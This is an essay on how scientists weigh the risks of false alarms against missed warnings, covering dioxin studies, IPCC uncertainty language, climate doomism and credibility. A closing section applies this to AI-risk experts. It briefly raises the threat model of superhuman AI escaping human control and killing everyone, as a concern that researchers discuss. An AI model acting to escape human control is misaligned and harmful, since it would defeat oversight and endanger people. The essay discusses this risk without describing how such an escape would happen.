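The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists run this risk well before they reach a conclusion. In the 1970s toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and checked their livers for tumours. Other pathologists examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990, and each review produced different counts. The seven experts who did the 1990 review, at the paper industry's request, disagreed so much that they resorted to majority votes.

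A pathologist who classes every borderline growth in rats' livers as harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, which may expose people to a poison, while classing them all as cancer will make it look more dangerous than it is and may burden industry with needless costs. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because they could recognise the high-dose rats by other liver damage.

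### A threshold for warning

Suppose scientists can either warn of a danger or say nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the cost of a missed warning and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Silence has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and a warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Warning is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

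If a missed warning harms society 19 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for a warning is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. Society should then want to hear about a danger even if there is a 94% chance that it isn't real. But a false alarm may harm a scientist's reputation more than a missed warning would. If it would do four times as much harm, her own threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. When she puts the probability of a danger at 30%, society would benefit from a warning but she would do better to keep quiet, even if her estimate is exactly right.

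The formula makes simplifying assumptions, including that a warning prevents all the harm. If people could avoid only half of it, silence would do 9.5 times as much harm to society as a false alarm, and the threshold would rise from 5% to about 9.5%. The threshold can also be much higher. Evacuating a city may do more harm than the storm would, and then even an official who cares only about the public should wait until the danger is more likely than not.

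### Surprising claims and alarming claims

One reason to require strong evidence, whatever the consequences of error, is that surprising claims are less likely to be true to begin with, so they need more evidence to become probable. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, using a test that detects 80% of real effects and wrongly reports an effect in 5% of cases where there is none. If only 10 of the hypotheses are true, about 8 true ones and 50 false ones will pass, so a hypothesis that passes has only a 14% chance of being true. If 500 are true, about 400 true ones and 25 false ones will pass, and the chance rises to 94%.

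This justifies demanding more evidence for surprising claims, but not for alarming ones as such. A further rise in sea level is alarming without being surprising. Brysse and colleagues thought it "probably a good thing" that new claims bear the burden of proof, since this protects science from fads. They objected to that burden where delay could do harm.

An improbable claim can also justify a warning. The surprising hypothesis that passed the test is probably false, but its 14% chance of being true is well above the 5% threshold.

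### Leaving the decision to others

Scientists might avoid the problem by reporting probabilities and letting other people decide what to do. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagined a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test for live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children needs to be surer that it is safe than a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe may give one of them the wrong verdict, but if she tells both the probability that it is safe, each can decide whether that is high enough.

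Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 90% accepts the hypothesis that it is 90%, and must again decide whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that ordinary science does not seem to fit his view, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities.

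*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) similarly defended the principle that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. Betz based this ideal on the democratic view that elected institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should choose society's goals. He argued that when scientists can't support a precise probability, they can give a range, describe an outcome as possible, or state what follows if one accepts a certain rate of error. In his view, they can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the fact that plutonium is toxic. His example was the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, which tells authors to make less precise statements when they know less.

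Douglas objected that even a statement of uncertainty may be wrong, so scientists must still judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replied that some hedged statements are so weak that there is no practical doubt they are true. But such a safe statement may be of little use to its audience. In 2007 the IPCC was certainly right that it could not rule out a sea level rise of more than 59 centimetres, yet people still quoted that figure as the maximum.

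Rougier and Crucifix (2014), in *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy*, argued that officials need an expert's total uncertainty, including doubts about the models. They said a forecast that holds only "assuming that the simulator is correct" is worthless to officials, who are even less able than the expert to judge whether it is. Rougier and Crucifix admitted that honest uncertainty ranges can be too wide to help anyone choose between policies, and warned that officials may pass over an honest expert for one who sounds more certain.

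Scientists also make choices when they report a probability. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele argued that for practical reasons advisers can't avoid value judgements when they communicate results. Suppose the evidence supports a probability between 60% and 70%, and a scientist must use the IPCC's terms, in which "about as likely as not" ends at 66% and "likely" starts there. The scientist risks a false alarm by choosing "likely" and a missed warning by choosing the weaker term. Reporting the range instead would still require a decision about whether to widen it to, say, 55% to 75%.

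Steele's point counts against the claim that scientists can keep values out completely. It is a weaker objection to Jeffrey's advice, because rounding 65% up or down misleads people much less than saying nothing about a 30% risk.

### One standard for every audience

The philosopher Stephen John rejected Betz's defence. In *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, he argued that the panel still has to "translate" its claims for its readers, so the problem of inductive risk remains. But he also argued for a high bar, because scientists who address the public speak to people with very different values, and a fixed, high standard lets all of them rely on what the scientists say.

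Suppose one government will act on a danger that is at least 20% likely, another requires at least 50%, and a third requires at least 90%. If scientists call a danger established only when they are 95% sure, all three governments can act on the announcement without asking about the scientists' politics. If the scientists lower their standard to 20%, the third government will no longer know which announcements meet its standard. This matters particularly for the IPCC, which advises countries with opposed interests.

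Bright (2018), in *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal*, attributes a related argument to the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who thought that scientists should keep their values out of their reasoning partly so that the people best placed to use the findings could do so. Letting values in can also make research less consistent. According to *Values Bias and Replicability*, scientists with different values will choose different methods and get conflicting results. The freedom that lets a worried scientist require less evidence for a warning also lets an industry's scientist require more.

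If scientists apply a fixed standard of 95%, a government that would act on a 20% probability hears nothing about dangers that fall between the two. But John's argument concerns what scientists should announce as established. They could keep a high standard for that and still publish probabilities for less certain dangers.

### Courts, cyclones and the weather

In *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues (2021) compared the IPCC's standards with those of courts. The IPCC reserves "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%, whereas civil courts in the United States and Britain generally require only that a claim be more likely than not. By the threshold formula, 50% is the right standard when a false alarm and a missed warning are equally harmful.

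Lloyd and colleagues wanted the IPCC to use "more likely than not" routinely alongside its stricter terms, because courts and policymakers often need to know whether a claim meets that standard. The IPCC's 2010 guidance left the phrase out of its main scale and mentioned it only as an optional extra. Lloyd and colleagues didn't argue that missed warnings are always worse than false alarms. Oreskes, one of Lloyd's colleagues on the paper, also co-wrote the 2013 paper on least drama, so the two papers are not independent criticisms of scientists' caution.

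Their main example was a 2019 review of tropical cyclones by 11 scientists. Using the conventional standard, which guards against false alarms, the scientists had low confidence that humans had affected the intensity of cyclones in any ocean basin. They then looked at the worldwide evidence and asked whether each claim was more likely true than not. By that standard, ten of them concluded that the strongest cyclones had become more intense since the early 1980s, and eight concluded that human activity had contributed. Someone who read only the first result could easily think they saw no sign of human influence.

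The lower standard will produce more false alarms, as Lloyd and colleagues accept. If scientists announce claims that are 55% likely, 45% of those claims will be wrong. Lloyd and colleagues deny asking scientists to lower their standards. They suggest reporting what the evidence supports at several levels of proof, which would give John's cautious audience the conclusions that meet a strict standard and give others those that meet a weaker one.

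Their complaint about courts is less persuasive, because they report that the studies lawyers typically present to link extreme weather to climate change have confidence levels above 90%. The conventional standard has not kept those studies out of court, but it may have discouraged scientists from publishing weaker evidence that a court would accept.

Courts also have to decide whether climate change caused a particular event. American courts have accepted evidence that a defendant's conduct doubled the risk of an injury. If warming increases the number of severe heatwaves from 10 to 20 a century, half of the 20 would not have happened without it, so there is an even chance that warming caused any given one. If warming adds only 2 heatwaves to the original 10, the chance is 2 in 12, or about 17%, even if scientists are 99% sure of the increase. Scientists can therefore be confident that warming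 raised the risk of an event without being confident that it caused the event.

Scientists disagree about how to study such events. The usual method estimates how much more likely warming made an event. In the "storyline" method, researchers take the event as given and study how warming changed it. They hold the wind pattern fixed and work out how the higher temperature and humidity affected the event's intensity, according to a 2025 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

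Critics feared that the storyline method would loosen scientific standards. Lloyd and Oreskes replied that the relative risks of overestimating and underestimating harm depend on the social context. In a 2022 lecture, *Values in Models and Attribution methods for Climate Change in Extreme Events*, Lloyd called the resistance "unproductive" and said the objections were misdirected.

The two methods also answer different questions, so the disagreement is not only about how much proof to require. Suppose warming makes a certain type of storm 10% wetter but half as common. A storyline study of one storm would correctly attribute the extra rain to warming, but the total rain from such storms would have fallen by 45% (0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55). Readers could wrongly conclude that the total had risen, and a lower standard of proof would not correct that misunderstanding. The usual method has the opposite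 weakness. If records are short or models simulate storms badly, it may detect no effect even though warming made the storm worse.

### Precaution without exaggeration

Some people respond to scientific caution by invoking the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, which Brysse and colleagues quote, governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This principle is about when to act and does not require scientists to raise their estimates.

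Suppose a town can spend $3 million on a barrier that would prevent a $100 million flood. If the chance of the flood is 5%, the expected loss is $5 million, so the barrier is worth building. If scientists understate the chance as 1%, the expected loss looks like only $1 million, and the town may reject the barrier even though it accepts the precautionary principle. If they exaggerate the chance as 20%, the town might pay up to $20 million for protection worth $5 million.

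The residents may dread floods enough to pay $7 million for the barrier, and that is their choice. But if scientists have already added a hidden safety margin to the probability, the town will add its own on top and end up more cautious than it intended. Exaggerating the risk therefore takes the decision away from the town, just as understating it does.

Stronger versions of precaution ignore probabilities. Jeffrey discussed the "minimax" rule of choosing the action with the least bad worst outcome. Since $3 million is less than $100 million, a town following this rule would build the barrier even if the chance of a flood were one in a billion. Jeffrey thought that maximum caution is sometimes wise but that nobody had explained when.

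### When silence passes for safety

Requiring strong evidence before announcing a danger does little harm if people understand that silence means only that scientists haven't established the danger. The requirement becomes an error if people take silence as evidence of safety.

In the dioxin experiment, rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than rats given none. Some toxicologists took this as a sign that dioxin has a threshold below which it doesn't cause cancer. But Douglas pointed out that each group had only about 50 rats, too few to detect a 1% increase in cancer. If the dose caused cancer in one extra rat per hundred, there would be about a 60% chance of no extra cases among 50 rats (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The same increase among a million people would mean 10,000 extra cases. Larger experiments would help, but even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

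A negative result should be more reassuring when the study was more likely to detect a real danger. Suppose the probability of a danger is 50% before a study with a 5% false alarm rate finds nothing. The probability then falls to 5% if the study had a 95% chance of detecting a real danger, but only to 46% if it had a 20% chance.

Brysse and colleagues wrote that refusing to give any estimate is perhaps "the ultimate version of under-prediction". That is true if readers treat the missing estimate as zero, but readers who understand that nobody knows the answer may worry more than they would if they were given a number.

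Reassuring claims need a standard of evidence too. Rudner wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly would have called off the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Compton said calculations had put the chance slightly lower. The physicists' analysis gave strong reasons to think a catastrophe impossible but contained no such figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made it up.

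Kent was mainly concerned with a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated from astronomical evidence that the chance was below 2 in 100 million, and described this as a safe limit. But with 6 billion people alive, a risk of that size would mean 120 expected deaths. Another group initially said that limits as high as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

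These figures were upper limits, so the real risk could have been far smaller. There were also strong theoretical reasons to think the feared process could not happen. But Kent calculated that the risk of destroying the Earth would have to be no more than about one in a million billion per year to be consistent with official policy on radiation hazards, even if one placed no value on future generations. The astronomical evidence could not show that the risk was that low, so the case for running the collider had to rest on the theory.

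## Does restraint protect scientists' credibility?

Scientists may demand strong evidence before warning people partly so that their later warnings will be believed. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, described a "crying wolf principle" to Brysse and colleagues: if scientists cry wolf too often, people stop believing them, "and the sky does fall in". On this view, restraint now means people will listen later, which could justify projections that are slightly too low. The argument works only if people lose trust in scientists whose alarming claims prove wrong and keep trusting scientists who hold back.

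### Doomism and severe warnings

Doomism is the belief that it is too late to prevent climate catastrophe, so action is pointless, as in "extinction is certain whatever we do." Warning of severe but avoidable harm isn't doomism, however frightening the harm. For example, "outdoor work will become deadly in parts of the tropics unless emissions fall" gives people a reason to cut emissions. It also isn't doomism to say that the world will miss a particular target, because limiting warming to 1.7°C rather than 2°C would still reduce the damage.

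The climate scientist Michael Mann, a well-known critic of doomism, said in a talk covered in Harvard Gazette's *Forget 'doomers.' Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024) that the science doesn't justify doomism and that it can lead to inaction. The "doomers" he described believe that the Arctic and other sources have already released enough methane to make extinction-level warming unavoidable. They cite the "Great Dying" of about 250 million years ago, which killed some 90% of species and which some researchers have blamed on methane from the ocean. Mann attributed the warming in that period to carbon dioxide from volcanoes, and said that present-day evidence doesn't support the methane theory either.

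Mann also argues that polluters and oil-producing states encourage doomism because it sidelines the people most likely to campaign against them. The evidence for this is thinner. In Scientific American's *Climate Deniers Shift Tactics to 'Inactivism'*, his example was Guy McPherson, who predicted that climate change would end life on Earth in about ten years. Mann said that conservative media networks broadcast McPherson's interviews, but he had no evidence that fossil fuel companies funded McPherson. The networks may have only wanted viewers, though doomism could still help companies that did nothing to spread it.

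Mann and Hotez (2025), in *Action on climate change faces new threat*, stretch the term further. They define "soft doomism" as the view that cutting emissions is not enough to prevent catastrophic warming, and apply it to James Hansen and the British climate scientist Kevin Anderson. Hansen had written that the 1.5°C and 2°C targets were dead and had argued for geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight back into space. Geoengineering may be dangerous, but Hansen would not propose it if he thought action was pointless.

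Mann and Hotez also wrote that rapid cuts could still prevent 1.5°C of warming. A year later, warming peaked at about 1.7°C in even the lowest of the new standard emissions scenarios. Hansen now looks right about the 1.5°C target and too gloomy about the 2°C target. Scientists can also lose credibility by reassuring people that a target is within reach if the world then misses it.

### "The Uninhabitable Earth"

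In July 2017 the journalist David Wallace-Wells published "The Uninhabitable Earth" in *New York* magazine. He wrote that without far more aggressive action, parts of the planet would "likely become close to uninhabitable" as soon as the end of the century. Sierra Club's *Fear Factor*, which defended the article, called it the most-read in the magazine's history. Axios (2017) reported that Mann objected to its "doomist framing". By the strict definition, the article was not doomist, because its warning depended on what people did next.

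Scientists who reviewed the article for Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on "The Uninhabitable Earth" gets wrong* (2017) gave it an average credibility score of −0.7, on a scale from −2 to +2. They found mistakes that made the danger look worse. For example, one research group had corrected a satellite record that had shown less warming than other records, and Wallace-Wells wrongly presented this as evidence that the world had been warming since 1998 "more than twice as fast as scientists had thought". Carl Mears, of that group, explained that the correction multiplied the record's warming trend by about 2.6 if it started in 1998, an unusually hot year, but by only 1.6 if it started in 1999.

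One reviewer, Daniel Swain, a climate scientist in California, thought the article described some of the worst consequences accurately but did not convey how likely they were. Another, Alexis Berg, wanted it to say that it relied on high emissions, high climate sensitivity or both. A third, Pierre Friedlingstein of the University of Exeter, feared that such an article was "too easy to prove" wrong, which would let people dismiss the whole problem as exaggerated. This is the credibility argument in its simplest form, but the review did not test his prediction about how readers would react.

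Not all the reviewers disliked the article. David Archer, of the University of Chicago, found errors in it but thought its overall thrust was within the bounds of the discussion people should be having. Victor Venema, of the University of Bonn, welcomed its attention to unlikely outcomes because they account for a large part of the total risk. Both wanted people to discuss such outcomes but criticized Wallace-Wells for factual mistakes, some of which the magazine corrected within a week.

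Wallace-Wells later became more hopeful. "I wouldn't say an uninhabitable earth," he told WBUR (2022), though he still expected conditions to get worse. In "Beyond Catastrophe", an article discussed on WNYC's *David Wallace-Wells on the 'New Climate Reality'*, he wrote that the most extreme futures had become less likely. Clean energy had become cheaper, and the highest emissions scenario, RCP8.5, had made the earlier outlook seem worse than it was. So his 2017 warning was partly exaggerated and partly outdated by later changes. It did not ruin his career, since by 2022 he was writing for the *New York Times*.

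### "Deep Adaptation"

Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, came much closer to doomism. His 2018 paper "Deep Adaptation" argued that climate change would inevitably cause societies to collapse in the near term. When a journal's reviewers asked for major changes, he published it himself instead. It reached a large audience, including supporters of the protest movement Extinction Rebellion.

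In 2020 Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt published a detailed critique of Bendell's paper. They argued that he had relied on fringe claims about Arctic methane and had treated possible feedbacks as certain. They also argued that even a correct forecast of 4°C of warming would not prove that governments, farms and trade must fail, because that also depends on how people respond. Bendell revised the paper that year but still expected collapse.

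He wanted people to prepare for collapse, decide what to give up and save what they could, and he believed that accepting the worst could move them to act. His critics thought it would discourage them from cutting emissions. Both were psychological claims that an experiment could test.

### Seventy-nine forecasts of apocalypse

In *Apocalypse now*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected forecasts of climate catastrophe to see what they had in common. Their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), counts 79 of them since 1970. The 11 made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and the 68 made later put it at 21. By the end of 2020, 48 of the forecast dates had passed without the predicted catastrophe. Two of the forecasters, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich and the future King Charles III, had each made several such predictions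 with great confidence.

Forecasters mentioned uncertainty in about 57% of the 79 forecasts, in 81% of those by scientists and in less than half of the others. Scientists therefore made at least about 18 of the forecasts. If they made 18, and half of the other 61 included a mention of uncertainty, the total would be 18 × 0.81 + 61 × 0.5 ≈ 45, or 57% of 79. If scientists made fewer, the total would be too low. But the scientists counted here can include people who don't study the climate, such as Ehrlich.

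The record of 48 failures out of 48 is less damning than it sounds. As Rode noted, people can only observe a truly apocalyptic forecast failing, because nobody would be left to record a success. Some of the forecasts were also deadlines for action. If someone says in 2009 that the world has ten years to prevent a collapse, an uneventful 2019 doesn't prove them wrong, because the collapse wasn't due that year, but it does make the next ten-year deadline harder to take seriously.

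Rode and Fischbeck argued that repeated failed forecasts can undermine trust in the underlying science. Their data cannot establish this, because they studied forecasts and search results, not what people believed. They found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. If so, the public mostly hears from the forecasters who hedge least, who are often not scientists. Careful climate scientists can then lose credibility because of claims made by other people, such as celebrities.

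Newspapers can also turn a careful report into a false alarm. In 2018 the *Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". An essay in *Asterisk* called this an obvious misrepresentation, because the IPCC had given 2030 as an approximate deadline for limiting warming to 1.5°C, not as the date when catastrophe would become unavoidable. If 2030 passes without an obvious disaster, many people will remember the headline and blame the scientists.

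### Tipping points and the 1.5°C target

Talk of tipping points may encourage the same mistake. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that the term suggests more precision than scientists have. One review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, between 1.4°C and 8.0°C of warming. In some models, the circulation collapses in some runs but not in others with identical emissions, so there may be no single threshold.

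Governments negotiated a precise target of 1.5°C, but the climate does not change abruptly at that temperature. Interviews and surveys in 2017 found that participants in the UN climate talks commonly confused such targets with tipping points. Kopp and colleagues suggest that this confusion could damage credibility when the world passes 1.5°C and no obvious tipping point appears. It could also encourage doomism among people who believe that passing the target makes catastrophe certain.

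Kopp and his co-authors present both effects as hypotheses, and the evidence so far is mixed. A survey in Britain found that people had less confidence in society's ability to respond to tipping points than to climate change in general. But in an experiment, people who read about tipping points felt no less able to control climate change than people who read about gradual warming. Michael Oppenheimer, one of Kopp's co-authors, also co-wrote the 2013 paper on least drama. He evidently thinks scientists can both understate a danger in their projections and describe it in misleadingly dramatic terms.

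### Experiments on gloom and advocacy

In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and more than 200 colleagues published the largest test of gloomy messages. They tried 11 short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. One presented alarming facts about climate change to provoke negative emotions. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention. The researchers also offered to plant trees if participants completed a tedious task. None of the 11 interventions made people do more of the task, and the gloomy message made them do less.

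That result partly supports Mann, because the alarming message led people to talk more but put less effort into the tree-planting task. But the message did not say it was too late to act, so the result did not test doomism. The task also took only a few minutes and came right after the reading. Someone upset by the message might skip a dull task but still vote differently a year later. Every intervention had small effects on beliefs and support for climate policy, at most 2% or 3%.

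John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether scientists lose credibility by taking sides on policy. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that in the summer of 2014 the team asked American adults to read a biography of a fictional scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The posts represented six levels of advocacy. The mildest reported that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million, and the strongest recommended particular policies, such as limiting emissions from coal plants. Participants then rated the credibility of Wilson and of scientists in general, according to Eos.

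Wilson's credibility ratings barely changed, except that they fell slightly when he called for more nuclear power plants. They did not fall when he called for limits on coal plants, so people seem to have reacted to the policy rather than to his recommending one. The sample was 1,235 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Six equal groups would have about 206 people each, enough to detect a large loss of credibility but not to reliably detect a small one. If advocacy lowered the ratings by a fifth of a standard deviation, a comparison of two such groups would miss the loss nearly half the time.

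People often take Kotcher's study as permission for scientists to speak out. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes the climate scientist Simon Donner, who welcomed the findings but warned against treating them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions. The experiment also didn't test how alarming claims affect credibility. Wilson never made a frightening prediction that turned out to be false, and participants heard from him only once.

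Research on weather warnings tests the crying wolf principle more directly. In a 2015 experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants repeatedly decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. People who received many false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no clear difference. Participants made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing. Another study that year found that Americans in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves from tornadoes.

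So the principle holds for warnings that people can check by the next morning. Climate projections are different, because hardly anyone keeps a record of what scientists predicted 30 years ago. A scientist who raises a false alarm about 2050 may lose little trust by 2030, unless opponents of climate policy keep reminding people of the prediction.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Scientists could perhaps avoid choosing between alarm and restraint by stating the odds. Suppose a scientist warns of ten unrelated dangers, each with a 20% probability, and two of them occur. People who heard ten predictions of disaster will think she was wrong eight times, while those who heard the probabilities will think she was right, because two in ten is 20%.

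Many experts hesitate to state uncertainty. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of research on prediction, reports that they fear giving critics an opening and being misinterpreted by the public. Some listeners do use uncertainty to believe what they already wanted to believe. But stating it seems to reduce trust only slightly. In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that a numerical range around a figure hardly reduced trust in the figure or its source. Vague verbal statements, such as saying that the true figure could be higher or lower, reduced trust more.

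Lauren Howe and colleagues tested sea level predictions on a national sample of Americans in 2019. Trust in scientists increased when the prediction included both a best case and a worst case, but not when it included only a worst case. The gain disappeared when the text also said that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. This suggests that caveats like the IPCC's in 2007 about sea level, which admit that the worst case is unknown, may earn scientists less trust than a range that leaves something out.

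### What is the credibility for?

David Spratt and Ian Dunlop, a former chair of the Australian Coal Association, argued against restraint in *What Lies Beneath*, a 2018 report published by Breakthrough, a small Australian think tank. They said that the IPCC's caution leads it to neglect outcomes that could end civilisation, and that risk managers should start with those outcomes instead of the most likely ones.

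Spratt and Dunlop's later work illustrates the risk of less restraint. In 2019 they published a scenario of extreme warming by 2050, and news outlets reported that civilisation could end within about 30 years. Climate scientists called the claim speculative. Spratt and Dunlop had offered a scenario, not a forecast, but readers of the headlines could not have known that.

Brysse and colleagues raised a more basic objection. They noticed that Shanklin had mixed up two stories. The boy who cried wolf lost his credibility, so people ignored a real danger. Chicken Little, who thought the sky was falling, kept her credibility but misused it, and the animals who believed her panicked and were eaten by a fox. Scientists who never risk their credibility on a warning avoid both outcomes, but Brysse and colleagues asked, "What is credibility being preserved for?"

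The answer depends on how much false alarms reduce trust. Suppose ten real dangers arise over several decades. A restrained panel warns of three, and people act on 90% of its warnings, so they avoid 2.7 harms on average. A bolder panel warns of eight but also gives false alarms, so people act on only 60% of its warnings. They still avoid 4.8 harms on average. The restrained panel does better only if false alarms lead people to act on less than about 34% of the bolder panel's warnings (2.7 ÷ 8), or if responding to false alarms is itself very costly. The weather studies found no loss of trust nearly that large, though they tested much smaller dangers.

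Restraint is also poor protection from determined critics. The climatologist Stephen Schneider described the conflict between a scientist's duty to include every caveat and the need to win public attention with "scary scenarios". He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped "that means being both". Brysse and colleagues show that critics have often quoted the scary scenarios and left out the hope, which makes Schneider seem to recommend the exaggeration he was worried about.

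Scientists may find their peers harder to satisfy than the public. In 2024 the *Guardian* surveyed senior IPCC authors, and 383 of the 843 it contacted replied. According to Common Dreams, 77% of them expected at least 2.5°C of warming by 2100, and many described themselves as hopeless or scared. The forecasts were unremarkable, since current policies lead to roughly 2.8°C. But according to Slashdot's *Climate Scientists Respond To Attacks on Objectivity*, some respondents said that other scientists had ridiculed them for expressing fear. They had broken a norm against showing emotion, and following that norm protects a scientist's standing among colleagues whether or not it affects public trust.

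### Trust and politics

In November 2009 hackers published e-mails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and critics claimed they showed misconduct. Inquiries later cleared the scientists of fraud. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed Americans soon after the e-mails appeared and found that trust in climate scientists had fallen, but mainly among conservatives and people who were strongly individualistic. The conservative newspapers that attacked NASA over its 1992 Arctic ozone warning were also writing for readers who disliked environmental regulation.

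The largest recent survey suggests that this pattern is not universal. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and found moderately high trust in scientists, averaging 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. People on the right trusted scientists less in the United States and several other Western countries, but elsewhere political views often made no difference, or people on the left trusted them less. The American gap has widened since April 2020, when 85% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. By late 2024 the figures were 66% and 88%. The decline followed arguments over the pandemic, and no failed climate forecast explains it.

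A scientist who lowers an estimate to satisfy one set of critics will now provoke another. Brysse and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no case in which environmentalists or the political left had criticised scientists for not being dramatic enough, but Mann and Hotez describe many such attacks. Self-described doomers accuse Mann and the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe of selling "hopium", and one critic with 75,000 followers on Twitter called them "hopium addicts". RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, has also complained that some activists who accept climate change misuse the science.

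Understatement can also destroy credibility when critics expose it quickly. NAPAP's director resigned soon after it published a mild summary on acid rain in 1987. Much less evidence exists on understatements that take decades to come to light, as one about sea level would. Coastal residents who relied on a figure of 59 centimetres may one day feel that scientists misled them, but no survey can yet measure that loss of trust.

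The available studies give scientists little reason to lower an estimate for the sake of credibility. Trust in climate scientists depends heavily on politics, at least in America, and stating a range does little to reduce it. Scientists have better reason to avoid false precision about dates and thresholds, since a missed deadline is easy to remember and mock. Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge physicist, predicted in 2012 that the Arctic would lose its summer sea ice by 2015 or 2016. RealClimate cites his dramatic predictions as evidence against least-drama bias. The Arctic still has summer sea ice. Wadhams's warning about a real decline would have held up much better if he had given a probability and a wider range of dates.

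## Do the same pressures act on experts who assess AI risk?

People who assess the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) can also lose credibility by raising a false alarm. But many of them work for the companies that build AI systems or depend on those companies for evidence. This gives them reasons to exaggerate the dangers and reasons to understate them, which climate scientists mostly lack. The gravest danger they discuss is that AI systems more capable than people will escape human control, which some researchers think could kill everyone.

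### Reasons to hold back

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any human job within 20 years. They could not, and funding for AI research fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, thinks embarrassment over such failed promises has made researchers reluctant to talk about very capable AI. Although Simon predicted a success rather than a disaster, his mistake could still discourage warnings, because anyone who warns that AI will overpower people must also predict that it will become powerful.

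This embarrassment should be fading. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician recently used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. But a researcher who accepts that AI is powerful may still fear that talk of extinction sounds like science fiction, which is the reputation trap Huw Price described.

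Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the race to build superhuman AI, accused his allies of giving in to that fear. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he complained that people who worried about extinction were talking to politicians about lesser dangers that sounded more respectable. He recalled urging guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI would start improving itself and wipe out humanity, perhaps beginning within three years.

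The story closely matches Hansen's complaint that glaciologists said less in public than they believed. It is also a single anecdote from a campaigner who was not free to share all the details.

Soares had some broader evidence that people respond well to blunt warnings. Before he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised it in private. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that the book became an instant bestseller and that a congressman held it up in Congress. But people who endorse or buy a book have chosen to respond to it, so their reactions don't show how a typical official would react to the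 warning.

Soares's example of the harm caution can do was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One of the drafters thought a milder bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary business regulation, because people who really feared extinction would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He conceded that the evidence fitted both views.

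Some people who share Soares's concern replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and that the companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 would not have supported a stricter version. They thought politicians became more receptive because of improvements in AI rather than braver campaigning. Others pointed out that the candid message is not always the most frightening one. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% may honestly worry that a badly planned halt would make things worse. She is not holding back, even if Soares thinks her estimate is much too low.

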